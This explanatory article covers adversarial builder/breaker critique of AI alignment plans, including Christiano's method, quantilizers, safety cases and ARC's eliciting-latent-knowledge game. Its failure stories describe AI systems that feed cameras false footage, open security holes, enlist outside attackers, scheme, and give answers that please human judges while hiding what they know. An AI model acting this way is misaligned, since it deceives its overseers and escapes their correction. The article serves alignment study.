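# Adversarial critique as a method for evaluating AI alignment proposals

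## What adversarial critique of an alignment plan is

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. An alignment proposal, or plan, describes a procedure for building or training the system and gives a reason to expect that it will behave as intended. For example, "Reward the model for answers that human reviewers approve of" is only a procedure, and it becomes a proposal when someone explains why a model trained this way would keep behaving well in situations the reviewers never saw.

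Adversarial critique is one way to judge an alignment plan. A critic looks for a counterexample, which is a specific, consistent scenario in which the developers follow the plan and the AI still does something they badly wanted to prevent. If the critic finds one, the plan's proponents repair or replace the plan, and the search begins again.

Most engineers find the faults in a design by building it and watching what goes wrong. Alignment researchers do this too, but they can't directly test plans for systems much more capable than the models they have. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) worry in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), that a strategy that works for human-level AI may break down soon afterwards and leave too little time to develop another. Any method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people stops working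 once they can, and experiments before that point may give no clear warning. Test results are also hard to interpret when an AI deceives its overseers, because an AI that does so successfully will appear to pass.

Red-teaming, probably the more familiar practice, tests a finished model. Testers send it inputs meant to bring out bad behaviour and record what it does. A critic of an alignment plan has no model to query, and instead attacks the argument that the plan's procedure will lead to good behaviour. The result is a scenario in which the plan fails, possibly involving a system that nobody can build yet. A red team's finding is hard to dispute, but it concerns one model, and the next may not share the fault. The critic's scenario applies to every model the procedure could produce, though people can reasonably disagree about whether it could happen.

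### A plan and a way to break it

In this method, a builder proposes a plan and argues for it, and a breaker looks for a way it fails. One person can play both roles. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) contains a short example.

The builder wants an AI whose actions produce results people like. The developers train a model to predict what the AI's cameras will show after any series of actions. They show people these predicted videos, ask which futures look good, and train a second model to predict the answers. The AI then searches for the actions whose predicted video would win the most approval.

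The breaker replies with a story in which the predicting model captures more about the world than the people judging the videos know. There may then be plans that gain influence over the world in ways the model can predict but the judges can't see. The AI could use that influence to take over the cameras and make them show false footage. Because false footage can look better than any future the AI could really bring about, the search will favor a plan that produces it, and the judges will approve that plan.

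Every component works as intended here. The first model correctly predicts what the cameras will show, the second correctly predicts what people would say about it, and the search finds the plan with the highest score. The plan fails because the builder assumed, without stating it, that a future which looks good on camera is good. Christiano thinks this kind of failure is fairly likely eventually, but far from certain, and perhaps a long way off. He does not present the story as a forecast, and needs it only to be consistent with what he knows about the world.

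The breaker can check whether a story is coherent by filling in the details. For example, the AI might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole too subtle for people to notice, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If the details are inconsistent, the breaker may have to abandon the story.

An obvious fix is to install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to have many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough system might get around them all, and because something is wrong if the owners have to keep adding sensors to protect themselves from their own AI. A more ambitious fix is to train AI assistants to point out consequences the judges missed. Several well-known proposals do this, including debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge.

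Christiano also has a failure story for that whole family. The AI may have found its picture of the world through an enormous search over possible pictures, and there may be no way to divide that search into pieces small enough for assistants to carry out and explain. The AI would then know about events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer, that the assistants could not discover. Developers who refuse to use such a model would fall behind competitors who use it, and those competitors would again face the problem of doctored footage. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call the problem of getting the model to report what it knows about such events "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

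### Christiano's procedure

Christiano wants to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He also wants the plan to be competitive, meaning it costs little more and performs little worse than the unsafe system it would replace. A plan fails if anyone can tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or is uncompetitive. Without the competitiveness requirement, a builder could win too easily by proposing an AI so limited that nobody would choose to use it.

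Christiano admits that this demanding standard may be impossible to meet, but he gives practical reasons for adopting it. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. A plan that has to work in every case has to work in simple, extreme ones, so researchers can spend much of their time on toy cases they can reason about. They also do not need to know in advance what future AI will look like.

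Christiano alternates between designing an algorithm and telling a story of how it could fail. If he can't think of a failure story for some class of algorithms, he tries to tell one that would rule out the whole class. If that doesn't work either, he fills in more details of the algorithm, because a concrete algorithm is easier to break than a vague one. When every algorithm he has considered seems bound to fail, he reviews the failure stories and tries to design one that handles those difficulties.

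When he can't find a new algorithm, he makes the failure stories more concrete to see whether they contradict each other or anything he knows. This may lead him to add an explicit assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI could use any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to gain influence. Such an assumption makes the problem easier, but the solution then depends on the assumption being true.

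The work can succeed by producing a precise algorithm that nobody can break. It can also succeed by producing a general account, built from many particular failures, of why alignment may be impossible or what further facts about the world it would depend on. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) offers something like the second for ELK, with a proof that a broad class of training strategies cannot guarantee an honest agent. In 2021 Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that at least looks unbreakable.

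Even the first kind of success would leave much work to do. Christiano expects convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful attempts to find a plausible failure story, but no proof of safety. Developers would then have to implement the algorithm, measure its overhead, and watch for unforeseen failures. He guesses that this applied work would be orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical work. He wants the two to proceed in parallel, partly because he thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight is coming.

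### Where the method comes from

Little of this is specific to AI. Abram Demski, in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), describes it as to some extent the ordinary method of philosophy, especially analytic philosophy. For example, one philosopher says that knowledge is justified true belief. Another describes a man who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. He has a justified true belief about the time, yet most people would hesitate to say that he knows it. Even a rare case like this counts against the definition, because the definition was supposed to cover every case.

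Cryptographers have also long tested designs by attacking them, and they learned early that designers are poor judges of their own work. The security writer Bruce Schneier is known for saying that anyone can create an algorithm that he himself can't break, and in *Schneier's Law* he traces the idea to Charles Babbage in 1864. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* he describes a client with no training who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's firm broke it in a day. The client fixed it, and the firm broke the new version in two days. Even if the firm had failed, Schneier would not have trusted the cipher, because a weak design can survive a first review.

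Rogaway writes in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004) that before 1982, cryptographers had confidence in a scheme only because smart people had failed to find an attack. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali then defined mathematically what it means for an encrypted message to stay private, and proved that a particular scheme met the definition, assuming that a certain computational problem is hard. Christiano likens his procedure to the early stage of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how somebody might learn a secret and only gradually turned the stories into definitions. He concedes that the alignment problem still lacks a precise statement, and that this is a reason to be more pessimistic about it than about most theoretical problems.

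Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drew on computer security for two fictional dialogues in November 2017. The first, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, distinguishes two skills. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines an attacker reading the password file, so he hides the file, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. A programmer with what Yudkowsky calls security mindset designs the system so that it never stores the passwords. It stores only a scrambled version of each, which can be used to check a typed password but not as a password itself, so the system's safety no longer depends on nobody reading the file. Yudkowsky thinks every secure system rests on a "safety-story", an account of why the system is safe, and that security mindset, the deeper skill, involves removing assumptions from that story.

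Security mindset gives a reason to care about unlikely counterexamples. An ordinary programmer may well ignore an input that crashes a system but doesn't let anyone steal anything. Someone with security mindset takes the crash seriously, because it proves that the designer's beliefs about the system were false, and nobody knows what else follows from that. Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to AI. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to improve itself very fast overnight, he answered that a plan shouldn't depend on that guess, and that the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it. In the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, he says that robustness can't be added at the end, which is an argument for attacking a plan before anyone builds it.

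The names "builder" and "breaker" come from the ELK report of December 2021, where Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between the two. The builder may respond to the breaker's scenario by asking for more details and arguing that the scenario is inconsistent or that the plan would still work.

Demski thinks it is more fruitful to see the game as a collaboration than as a contest, since both players want a plan that works. They divide the work of mapping out the possible plans. The breaker guards against accepting a plan that would fail, and the builder guards against rejecting one that would succeed. Cryptographers came to a similar view of attacks and proofs. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, treats them as complementary, since an attack shows how insecure a scheme is and a proof shows how secure it is. The scheme's security is fully known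 when the two results match.

Some recent alignment plans are written in a form that is easier for a breaker to attack. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) starts from a claim about the safety of an AI system and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests directly on evidence. A complete safety case should also explain how the developers have dealt with "defeaters", the considerations that would undermine a claim. The sketch ends by stating that its argument is not strong with current techniques.

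### What researchers dispute

Researchers disagree about whether the method leads to progress. A field that uses it for some years will have a long list of plans shown to fail. The list might mean that researchers are getting closer to a solution, or to understanding why there isn't one. It might also mean that they have learned little besides how to find flaws in plans.

It is also unclear how to treat a critic who feels sure that a whole approach is hopeless but can point only to small, fixable flaws. Demski thinks these flaws are worth finding either way, because they are useful criticism if the feeling is wrong and at least rule out successive versions of the plan if it is right. This leaves open how much fixing a flaw should reassure anyone, and how much weight the feeling deserves while nobody can describe a specific way the plan would fail.

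The last dispute is about which methods this criticism leads researchers to pursue. If any plausible counterexample defeats a plan, researchers may abandon simple methods that would have worked and look for elaborate ones that survive every counterexample. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, made this complaint in reply to Demski, saying that the game drives people into "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Demski suspected that any fault lies in how people play the game, not in the game itself.

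## Stating a plan so that it can be attacked

A builder who leaves a plan vague can escape almost any counterexample. Suppose the plan is to train a model on human feedback and monitor it carefully. A breaker describes a model that learns to fool its monitors, and the builder replies that careful monitoring would catch it. They can't settle this because the builder hasn't said what the monitoring consists of or how well it has to work.

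Demski, in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, calls a plan robust if the argument for it has at least these properties:

- It states its assumptions clearly. The breaker then knows what to attack, and the builder can't quietly add an assumption to get out of trouble.
- Each assumption is as plausible as possible, since any doubt about an assumption is a way the plan might fail.
- There are as few assumptions as possible, because each one adds another way to fail.
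- Each step of the reasoning is sound. Otherwise every assumption could be true and the plan could still fail.
- The conclusion is a meaningful safety guarantee. A perfect argument that a model will usually be polite would not help anyone much.

Small doubts about separate assumptions add up quickly. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) looked at a seven-component part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. If the components are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, since seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%. The researchers think developers would find this very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future.

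A plan can be stronger if more than one argument supports it. Demski suggests counting how many assumptions could fail without ruining the case for safety, and calls this number the "safety margin". For example, a plan might have three assumptions, A, B and C, and three arguments for its safety, one using A and B, one using A and C, and one using B and C. If only one assumption is false, the argument that doesn't use it still works, but no argument is left if two are false, so the safety margin is 1. A plan with a single argument has a margin of zero, and Demski would be very happy to have even such a plan.

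If each assumption independently has a 90% chance of being true, the argument from A and B alone has an 81% chance of holding, while the chance that at least one of the three arguments holds is about 97%. The gain is smaller if the same mistake could make two assumptions false. Demski also worries that people would inflate the safety margin. A paper might report a margin of six by counting arguments that no careful reader would accept.

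Most alignment plans are too vague to be assessed this way. Demski advises writing the plan in ordinary English and then asking which terms need a stricter definition before anyone can judge it. Words like "agent", "optimization" and "values" come up often, and Demski thinks confusion about them is part of what holds the field back.

### Quantilizers

Demski's model of a well-stated plan is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while working at MIRI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an AI whose job is to make money on the stock market. If its goal includes only money, an AI that always takes the highest-scoring action has no reason to avoid causing a crash. A quantilizer chooses at random among good actions instead of always taking the best one.

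The builder starts with a base distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible action, such as the chance that a human trader would take it. The AI ranks the actions by the score it predicts for each, and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to some fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by base probability. If q is 1, the AI imitates the trader. As q shrinks towards zero, the AI comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action the trader might conceivably take.

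The safety guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let p(a) be the base probability of action a, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Let c(a) be the action's hidden cost, which is never negative and which nobody needs to know. An action outside the top fraction has Q(a) = 0. For an action inside it, the AI divides the base probability by q, so that the probabilities it kept add up to 1 again. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets somewhat less.) So for every action:

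Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, which is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution.

For catastrophes, let c(a) be the chance that action a causes one. If the trader's actions carry a one-in-a-million risk per decision and q is 1%, the quantilizer's risk per decision is at most one in ten thousand.

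Taylor also showed that no other rule scores better within the same limit on cost. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, a breaker can suppose that all the cost lies in that action, which puts the rule over the limit. The best a rule can do is therefore to raise the highest-scoring actions to exactly 1/q times their base probability, as a quantilizer does.

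Demski likes the plan because it assumes little about what a catastrophe is. Developers only have to trust that samples from the base distribution rarely cause one, and don't have to list the ways an AI could.

A breaker can now ask what happens if the AI makes 10,000 decisions. The limit on total risk is 10,000 times one in ten thousand, which is 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. If each decision carried the maximum risk, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. The human trader's risk over the same 10,000 decisions would be about 1%.

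Three decisions are enough to break the plan. Suppose a catastrophe requires three particular actions in a row, each harmless without the others, and the trader takes each of them one time in a hundred. The trader would complete the sequence one time in a million. But if each action ranks highest when its turn comes, a quantilizer with q = 1% will take all three with certainty. The inequality still holds at every step. After the first two actions, the trader's own risk on the next decision is one in a hundred, and the inequality permits a hundred times that, which is 100%.

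The builder can fix this by ranking whole sequences of decisions, or whole policies for making them, and choosing from the top 1% of those. The risk from the three-action sequence is then at most one in ten thousand. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of this for a standard mathematical model of repeated decisions and gives an algorithm that computes the policy in a reasonable time. Over 10,000 decisions, though, the trader's 1% risk still becomes an upper bound of 100%. The builder has to allow fewer decisions, find a safer base distribution or raise q, and raising q makes the AI less useful.

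These attacks, and others that Taylor and later researchers found, bring out several assumptions that a short description of the plan leaves out:

- The AI makes few enough decisions for the total risk to stay small.
- The base distribution remains safe in situations that the AI's own earlier actions have created.
- Actions don't have large hidden benefits that cancel out large hidden harms. If half of a trader's actions do great unseen good and half do equal unseen harm, the average looks harmless, but the top 1% might all come from the harmful half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that the guarantee disappears if the hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large.
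- Developers can specify a suitable base distribution, and the AI samples from it accurately. In practice, as Carey points out, they have only some recorded human behaviour and a model trained to approximate it.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple tasks in which the AI's stated goal differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated robot was meant to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, so an ordinary reward-maximizing agent learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the reward-maximizing agents on all three tasks. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation of human players on two tasks, and only the strictest of them did much better than imitation on the hopping robot. The guarantee didn't cover the hopping robot, but it did cover a pinball game on which imitation did better. A developer therefore can't infer from a limit on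 expected harm how well the system will do its job.

A similar trade-off arises with language models. Developers can generate N answers to a question and keep the one that a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers are good) scores highest. This makes any given answer at most N times as likely as before, so the expected cost rises at most N-fold, as it does for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that this selection can go wrong when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers, because the highest-scoring answer is then more likely to be one the model has overrated. The paper's remedy is to lower the scores of answers the reward model is uncertain about.

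### Whole plans and components

A quantilizer limits how far the AI can stray from the base distribution, so much of the difficulty moves to choosing that distribution. If a human would take some brilliant action one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 1% will take it at most one time in ten million. To get an AI to do things that people would hardly ever think of, developers need a base distribution that makes those actions fairly likely but almost never leads to catastrophe. Finding such a distribution may be as hard as the original problem.

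*Shell games* (tsvibt, 2022) compares plans that move their difficulty around to a shell game in which the ball is always under a different shell. The post's main example is a medieval design for a perpetual-motion wheel. Weighted bars swing outwards on the way down, so they pull harder than the bars coming up. A critic asks where the energy to swing them out comes from, and the inventor decides to slide the weights sideways instead. The critic asks what keeps them there, so the inventor fixes them in place, and then has to explain how they get back in. The inventor can answer a question about any one part, but each answer relies on some other part to do the work.

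An alignment plan can leave its difficult part unexplained. A builder might describe an AI made of many parts, each too weak to be dangerous, that together can transform the world. Something in that system has to work out how to produce such large effects, and the weakness of the parts doesn't explain why it would aim at good ones. Or a builder might say that the AI is safe because its training taught it to use its knowledge well. If the AI has to discover new things after training, the builder needs to explain why its aims won't change as it learns. If it makes those discoveries during training, the question is how that training could produce them and still be safe enough to trust.

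To catch this, tsvibt asks what superhuman work the AI will do and when, how it becomes able to do it, and how it turns its thinking into large effects. The builder should also say what determines the direction of those effects, and how much depends on human judgement. A good plan might not have fixed answers to all of these questions, just as some buildings stay up even though different beams carry the load depending on where people put the furniture.

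*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (tsvibt, November 2025) advises newcomers to play builder and breaker mainly on full proposals, because otherwise they "won't learn about shell games". tsvibt recommends that they break about five proposals, do something else for a while, and then invent and break one or two of their own. This is one person's advice after about a decade of work on the problem, and tsvibt acknowledges offering it without evidence.

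Demski gives a related reason for starting with whole plans. The field has a list of recognised sub-problems, such as stopping an AI from exploiting errors in its reward, but no plan for combining their solutions. Someone who solves one sub-problem therefore can't be confident that the solution will ever be used in a complete plan. A reader commenting on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* added that nobody has yet managed to divide alignment into even two sub-problems that people can work on separately.

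Christiano and colleagues made the opposite choice with ELK and played the game on a single sub-problem. A component is easier to state precisely than a whole plan, and a breaker can often tell sooner whether a proposal has failed. ELK came out of Christiano's attempts to break whole plans like the one with the cameras, so it wasn't an arbitrary choice of component. Working on a component seems reasonable when the builder can say what the rest of the plan needs from it and what it can rely on in return. Demski agrees that careful enough statements of the sub-problems would remove the difficulty, but thinks researchers are still too confused about the main concepts to write them.

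### Safety cases and defeaters

Engineers in dangerous industries have long written down arguments for safety and objections to them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). AI companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

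The basic parts are claims, arguments and evidence. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes an argument as a rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim they want to establish. For example, the operators of a drone might claim that it can fly safely in the current wind. Their evidence could be a wind reading and test flights, and their argument would be that a drone that flew safely in stronger wind can fly safely now.

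Defeaters, or reasons for doubt, can concern any of these parts. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that the drone may meet unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes. Someone could turn that into a full counterexample by describing a flight that ends in a crash. But a defeater doesn't have to describe a failure, and may only point out that a test was unreliable or that a step in the reasoning is missing.

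Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers to work out what engineers should record about each defeater. Their list includes who found it and how, the reasoning and assumptions behind it, the conditions in which it applies, how serious it is, what anyone has done about it, and what risk remains. The breaker therefore has to be explicit, as well as the builder. Nobody can properly evaluate or answer an objection that comes without reasons, or show that it is wrong if the breaker doesn't say when it applies. Gohar and colleagues also want engineers to keep the objections they rejected, because later reviewers can learn as much from these as from the accepted ones.

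*Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases, requires a search for defeaters, partly to counter the writers' tendency to look for evidence that they are right. Critics may go further and build a "countercase", a structured argument for the opposite conclusion.

A team of six tried the method on a real AI safety case, working about one day a week for three months. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that an AI would need both some awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to do such harm, and that test results showed the model lacked at least one of these.

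In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026) describe how unclear terms hindered their review before they reached the argument. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" or made clear whether the system included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" might cover all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties.

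They then looked for counterexamples to the claim about stealth. DeepMind had supported it by saying that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. But in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither disaster required stealth. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold. Both were accidents, so they undermine DeepMind's premise about people but don't show that an AI could cause such harm on purpose.

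DeepMind listed several defeaters of its own, and the reviewers credited it with being unusually open about them. But DeepMind said only that the case would hold for the near future anyway. It didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable, so a reader can't tell whether the defeaters are minor doubts or reasons to reject the case.

Safety engineers also disagree about whether parts of a plan should be assessed separately. Feakins and colleagues object to writing a separate safety case for each stage of an AI's development, such as its initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. Some of the people who reviewed DeepMind's case see a need for component cases. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagine a robotics company that wants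 an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The company needs a safety argument for the whole system, but it didn't build the agent. It could build on a safety case from the agent's developer, though developers don't currently supply these to customers. The two positions are compatible if the company treats the developer's case as one part of its own argument and checks that the case's assumptions still hold for its robots.

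A complete set of claims and defeaters can still be worthless if nobody has thought hard about it. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm a decision someone has already made. The risk grows when people are in a hurry and can ask an AI to write the document, since the result may look coherent even if nobody involved understands the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want the person who approves a system to show that they can explain the safety case, challenge it, and predict what would change their mind. They have designed tests for this but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

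## Building a counterexample, step by step

The breaker in ARC's ELK report has to describe a complete situation in which the developers carry out the builder's training strategy and end up with a model that fails to report some of its latent knowledge. This is more than a safety case requires of a defeater, which may be only a doubt about a test. Christiano and colleagues test nine strategies this way, all for the same imaginary security system. The breaker answers every one, though some of the later answers are much less certain than the early ones.

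### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and a vast number of sensors and mechanical devices, which can stop even very sophisticated thieves if someone operates them in the right combination. The owner doesn't know how to do this, so an AI does it.

The AI works like the one in Christiano's earlier example. It searches for the series of actions whose footage, as forecast by a model called the predictor, people would rate most highly. Many action sequences are far too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. Keeping a thief out produces footage of a diamond on its pedestal, but so does swapping the diamond for a fake or feeding the camera a false picture.

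If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after the real one is gone, its calculations must account for the tampering somewhere. In that sense it contains information about the tampering, even though it outputs only a video. An owner who learned the simple fact that the video didn't match the room could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

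To access this knowledge, Christiano and colleagues give the predictor a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. The builder must find a way to train the reporter to answer honestly. The finished model must also be competitive with the original in accuracy, speed and training compute.

### How a round works

A round of the game has five steps:

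1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which is a description of how the predictor and the people might reason in a world where the strategy could fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that this wouldn't happen, by asking for more details and finding a contradiction in them, or by showing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

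If the builder wins the argument, the breaker needs a new test case. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy, though in practice the builder can often revise the good reporter first, perhaps by borrowing an idea from the bad one. Describing the good reporter also keeps the test fair by showing that an honest answer was possible in this case.

To win, the breaker has to argue that the model gives a bad answer despite knowing better. This involves three conditions:

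- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- Its answer is unambiguously wrong. The question should concern something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the case should be a clear one. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with it has clearly stolen it. It is much less clear what to say about someone who replaces its atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years.
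- The model knows that its answer is wrong. The best sign of this is that it correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

Suppose the AI plans to replace the diamond with a convincing fake, and the predictor predicts footage of a diamond because of the fake. If the reporter then says the diamond is still in the room, it meets all three conditions, provided the model can also predict how people talk about diamonds and rooms.

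The condition about knowledge is the hardest to define, and Christiano and colleagues have only informal tests for it. For example, something in the model's calculations should reliably track the fact, and this should improve the model's predictions. They think these tests are good enough for now, since every strategy they have considered fails in cases where nobody would seriously dispute what the model knew. If the players reach a strategy whose only failures are debatable, they will already have made a lot of progress.

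### The first round

The builder starts with the obvious strategy of training the reporter on easy questions. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens, including any clumsy tampering with the camera. People answer questions about these episodes, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The builder hopes the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI does things people can't follow. This hope is reasonable because the predictor already represents what is happening, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put that into words.

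For the test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from one node to another when the second depends directly on the first. The net also gives the probability of each value of a node, given the values of the nodes it depends on. A very small net for the vault might have nodes for whether a thief gets in, whether the diamond is on its pedestal, whether a false picture is in front of the camera, and what the camera shows.

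Suppose a thief gets in on one night in ten and always takes the diamond, and half the time also leaves a perfect picture of it in front of the camera. The camera will then show a diamond on 95% of nights, the 90% with no thief plus the 5% with a false picture. Someone who sees a diamond on camera should conclude that there is about a 5% chance it is gone. Reasoning from what a person sees to what probably happened is called inference. It can be extremely hard in a large net, because there may be an enormous number of possible explanations to compare. The conclusion also depends on the net, so someone whose net had no node for false pictures would see the same footage and feel certain that the diamond was safe.

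The breaker supposes that people also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one from the predictor's. For example, a person's net might have a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a thief's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there.

The builder's good reporter is the direct translator. It looks through the predictor's nodes for the points that contain the diamond and answers with whichever of the person's options covers them. The breaker's bad reporter is the human simulator. It takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and answers with that.

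The table shows how each of them would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it after holding a photograph in front of the camera | A badly placed photograph, with the thief visible behind it | No | No | Yes |
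| The diamond goes and a perfect false picture replaces it | A diamond | No | Yes | No |

The top and bottom rows have the same footage. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of the 197 proposals it received in a prize contest, also uses this comparison. The two reporters give different answers only in the bottom row, which can't be in the training data because the people who supply the answers would get it wrong. They therefore do equally well in training. If training produces the human simulator, the owner gains nothing, because the AI can still get a good rating by fooling the camera.

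The builder could reply that training would favour the direct translator over the human simulator anyway. Christiano and colleagues say that it isn't obvious which of the two would result, and that doubt is enough for a counterexample. But the breaker can't use just any reporter that fits the data. A reporter that answered honestly until 2022 and then said "banana" would fit all the data from before 2022, but they ignore it because ordinary safeguards against needless complexity would probably rule it out. The human simulator is a more serious candidate because the training answers came from people looking at footage.

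A chatbot could go wrong in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes one that has learned to say whatever the questioner is most likely to believe. The chatbot says it is honest, and when asked for an important insight, it blames all problems on the people the questioner already dislikes.

So far the breaker has assumed that people label the training data without mistakes. If they made mistakes, the human simulator would copy them and do better in training than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues leave this problem aside because they see several promising ways to reduce or tolerate errors, and because the strategy can fail even without errors. Assuming perfect data makes the objection stronger, since the builder can't answer it by promising more careful labeling.

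*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* later proved versions of both points in a mathematical model of training. If an evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent capable enough to get the best possible score will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training can still produce a simulator unless it has some way to favor one top-scoring agent over another. In the paper's example, a model learns to judge computer code from a programmer's correct labels. It may learn to predict whether code works or whether the programmer would think it works, and these predictions differ only when a bug is too subtle for the programmer to notice. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) used the same distinction in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* to motivate small experiments with language models.

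### Three attempts at better data

The first strategy fails because every answer came from someone watching the footage, so a reporter that imitates such a person gets a perfect score. The builder now looks for training cases where the people watching would be wrong but someone else knows the truth.

A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the correct answers, since the operator knows what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has exploited them, and decides that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong in training, while the direct translator gets it right.

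The breaker responds with a better simulator, which still uses only human ideas but checks all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. Perfect inference isn't always possible, even with a great deal of computing power. For example, an operator could encrypt a message so that nobody could work out what it said. The breaker therefore assumes only that the reporter makes the best inferences it can.

If the predictor correctly predicted that the footage would look normal, it must have detected the weakness that the operator used, and then the reporter can detect it too. If the predictor failed to detect it, the direct translator would also get the answer wrong. Either way, no training example favours the direct translator. The two reporters give different answers only later, when the AI finds an attack that depends on physics people don't understand, such as an innocent-looking way to corrupt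 a computer's memory through some property of its transistors. The simulator can't account for such an attack, so it reports that nothing is wrong.

If people lack the necessary knowledge, the builder can try to give it to them. AI assistants could run experiments, examine arguments and teach people what they find. Proposals for training such assistants include debate and iterated amplification, which divides hard tasks into pieces small enough for people to check. These proposals may have serious problems, but the breaker doesn't use them. Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants work well and report honestly. With the assistants' help, an operator can carry out and correctly label attacks that no unaided person would understand, so the previous simulator now fails in training.

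The breaker replies that science, even with AI assistants, may take much more computation to reach the knowledge the predictor has. The predictor got that knowledge from gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which makes many small adjustments to the network to improve its predictions. Nobody has to understand these adjustments, whereas science proceeds by steps that people understand. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. They think it very plausible that a model which could also explain why a protein folds as it does would take far more computation to train than a more powerful future version of AlphaFold.

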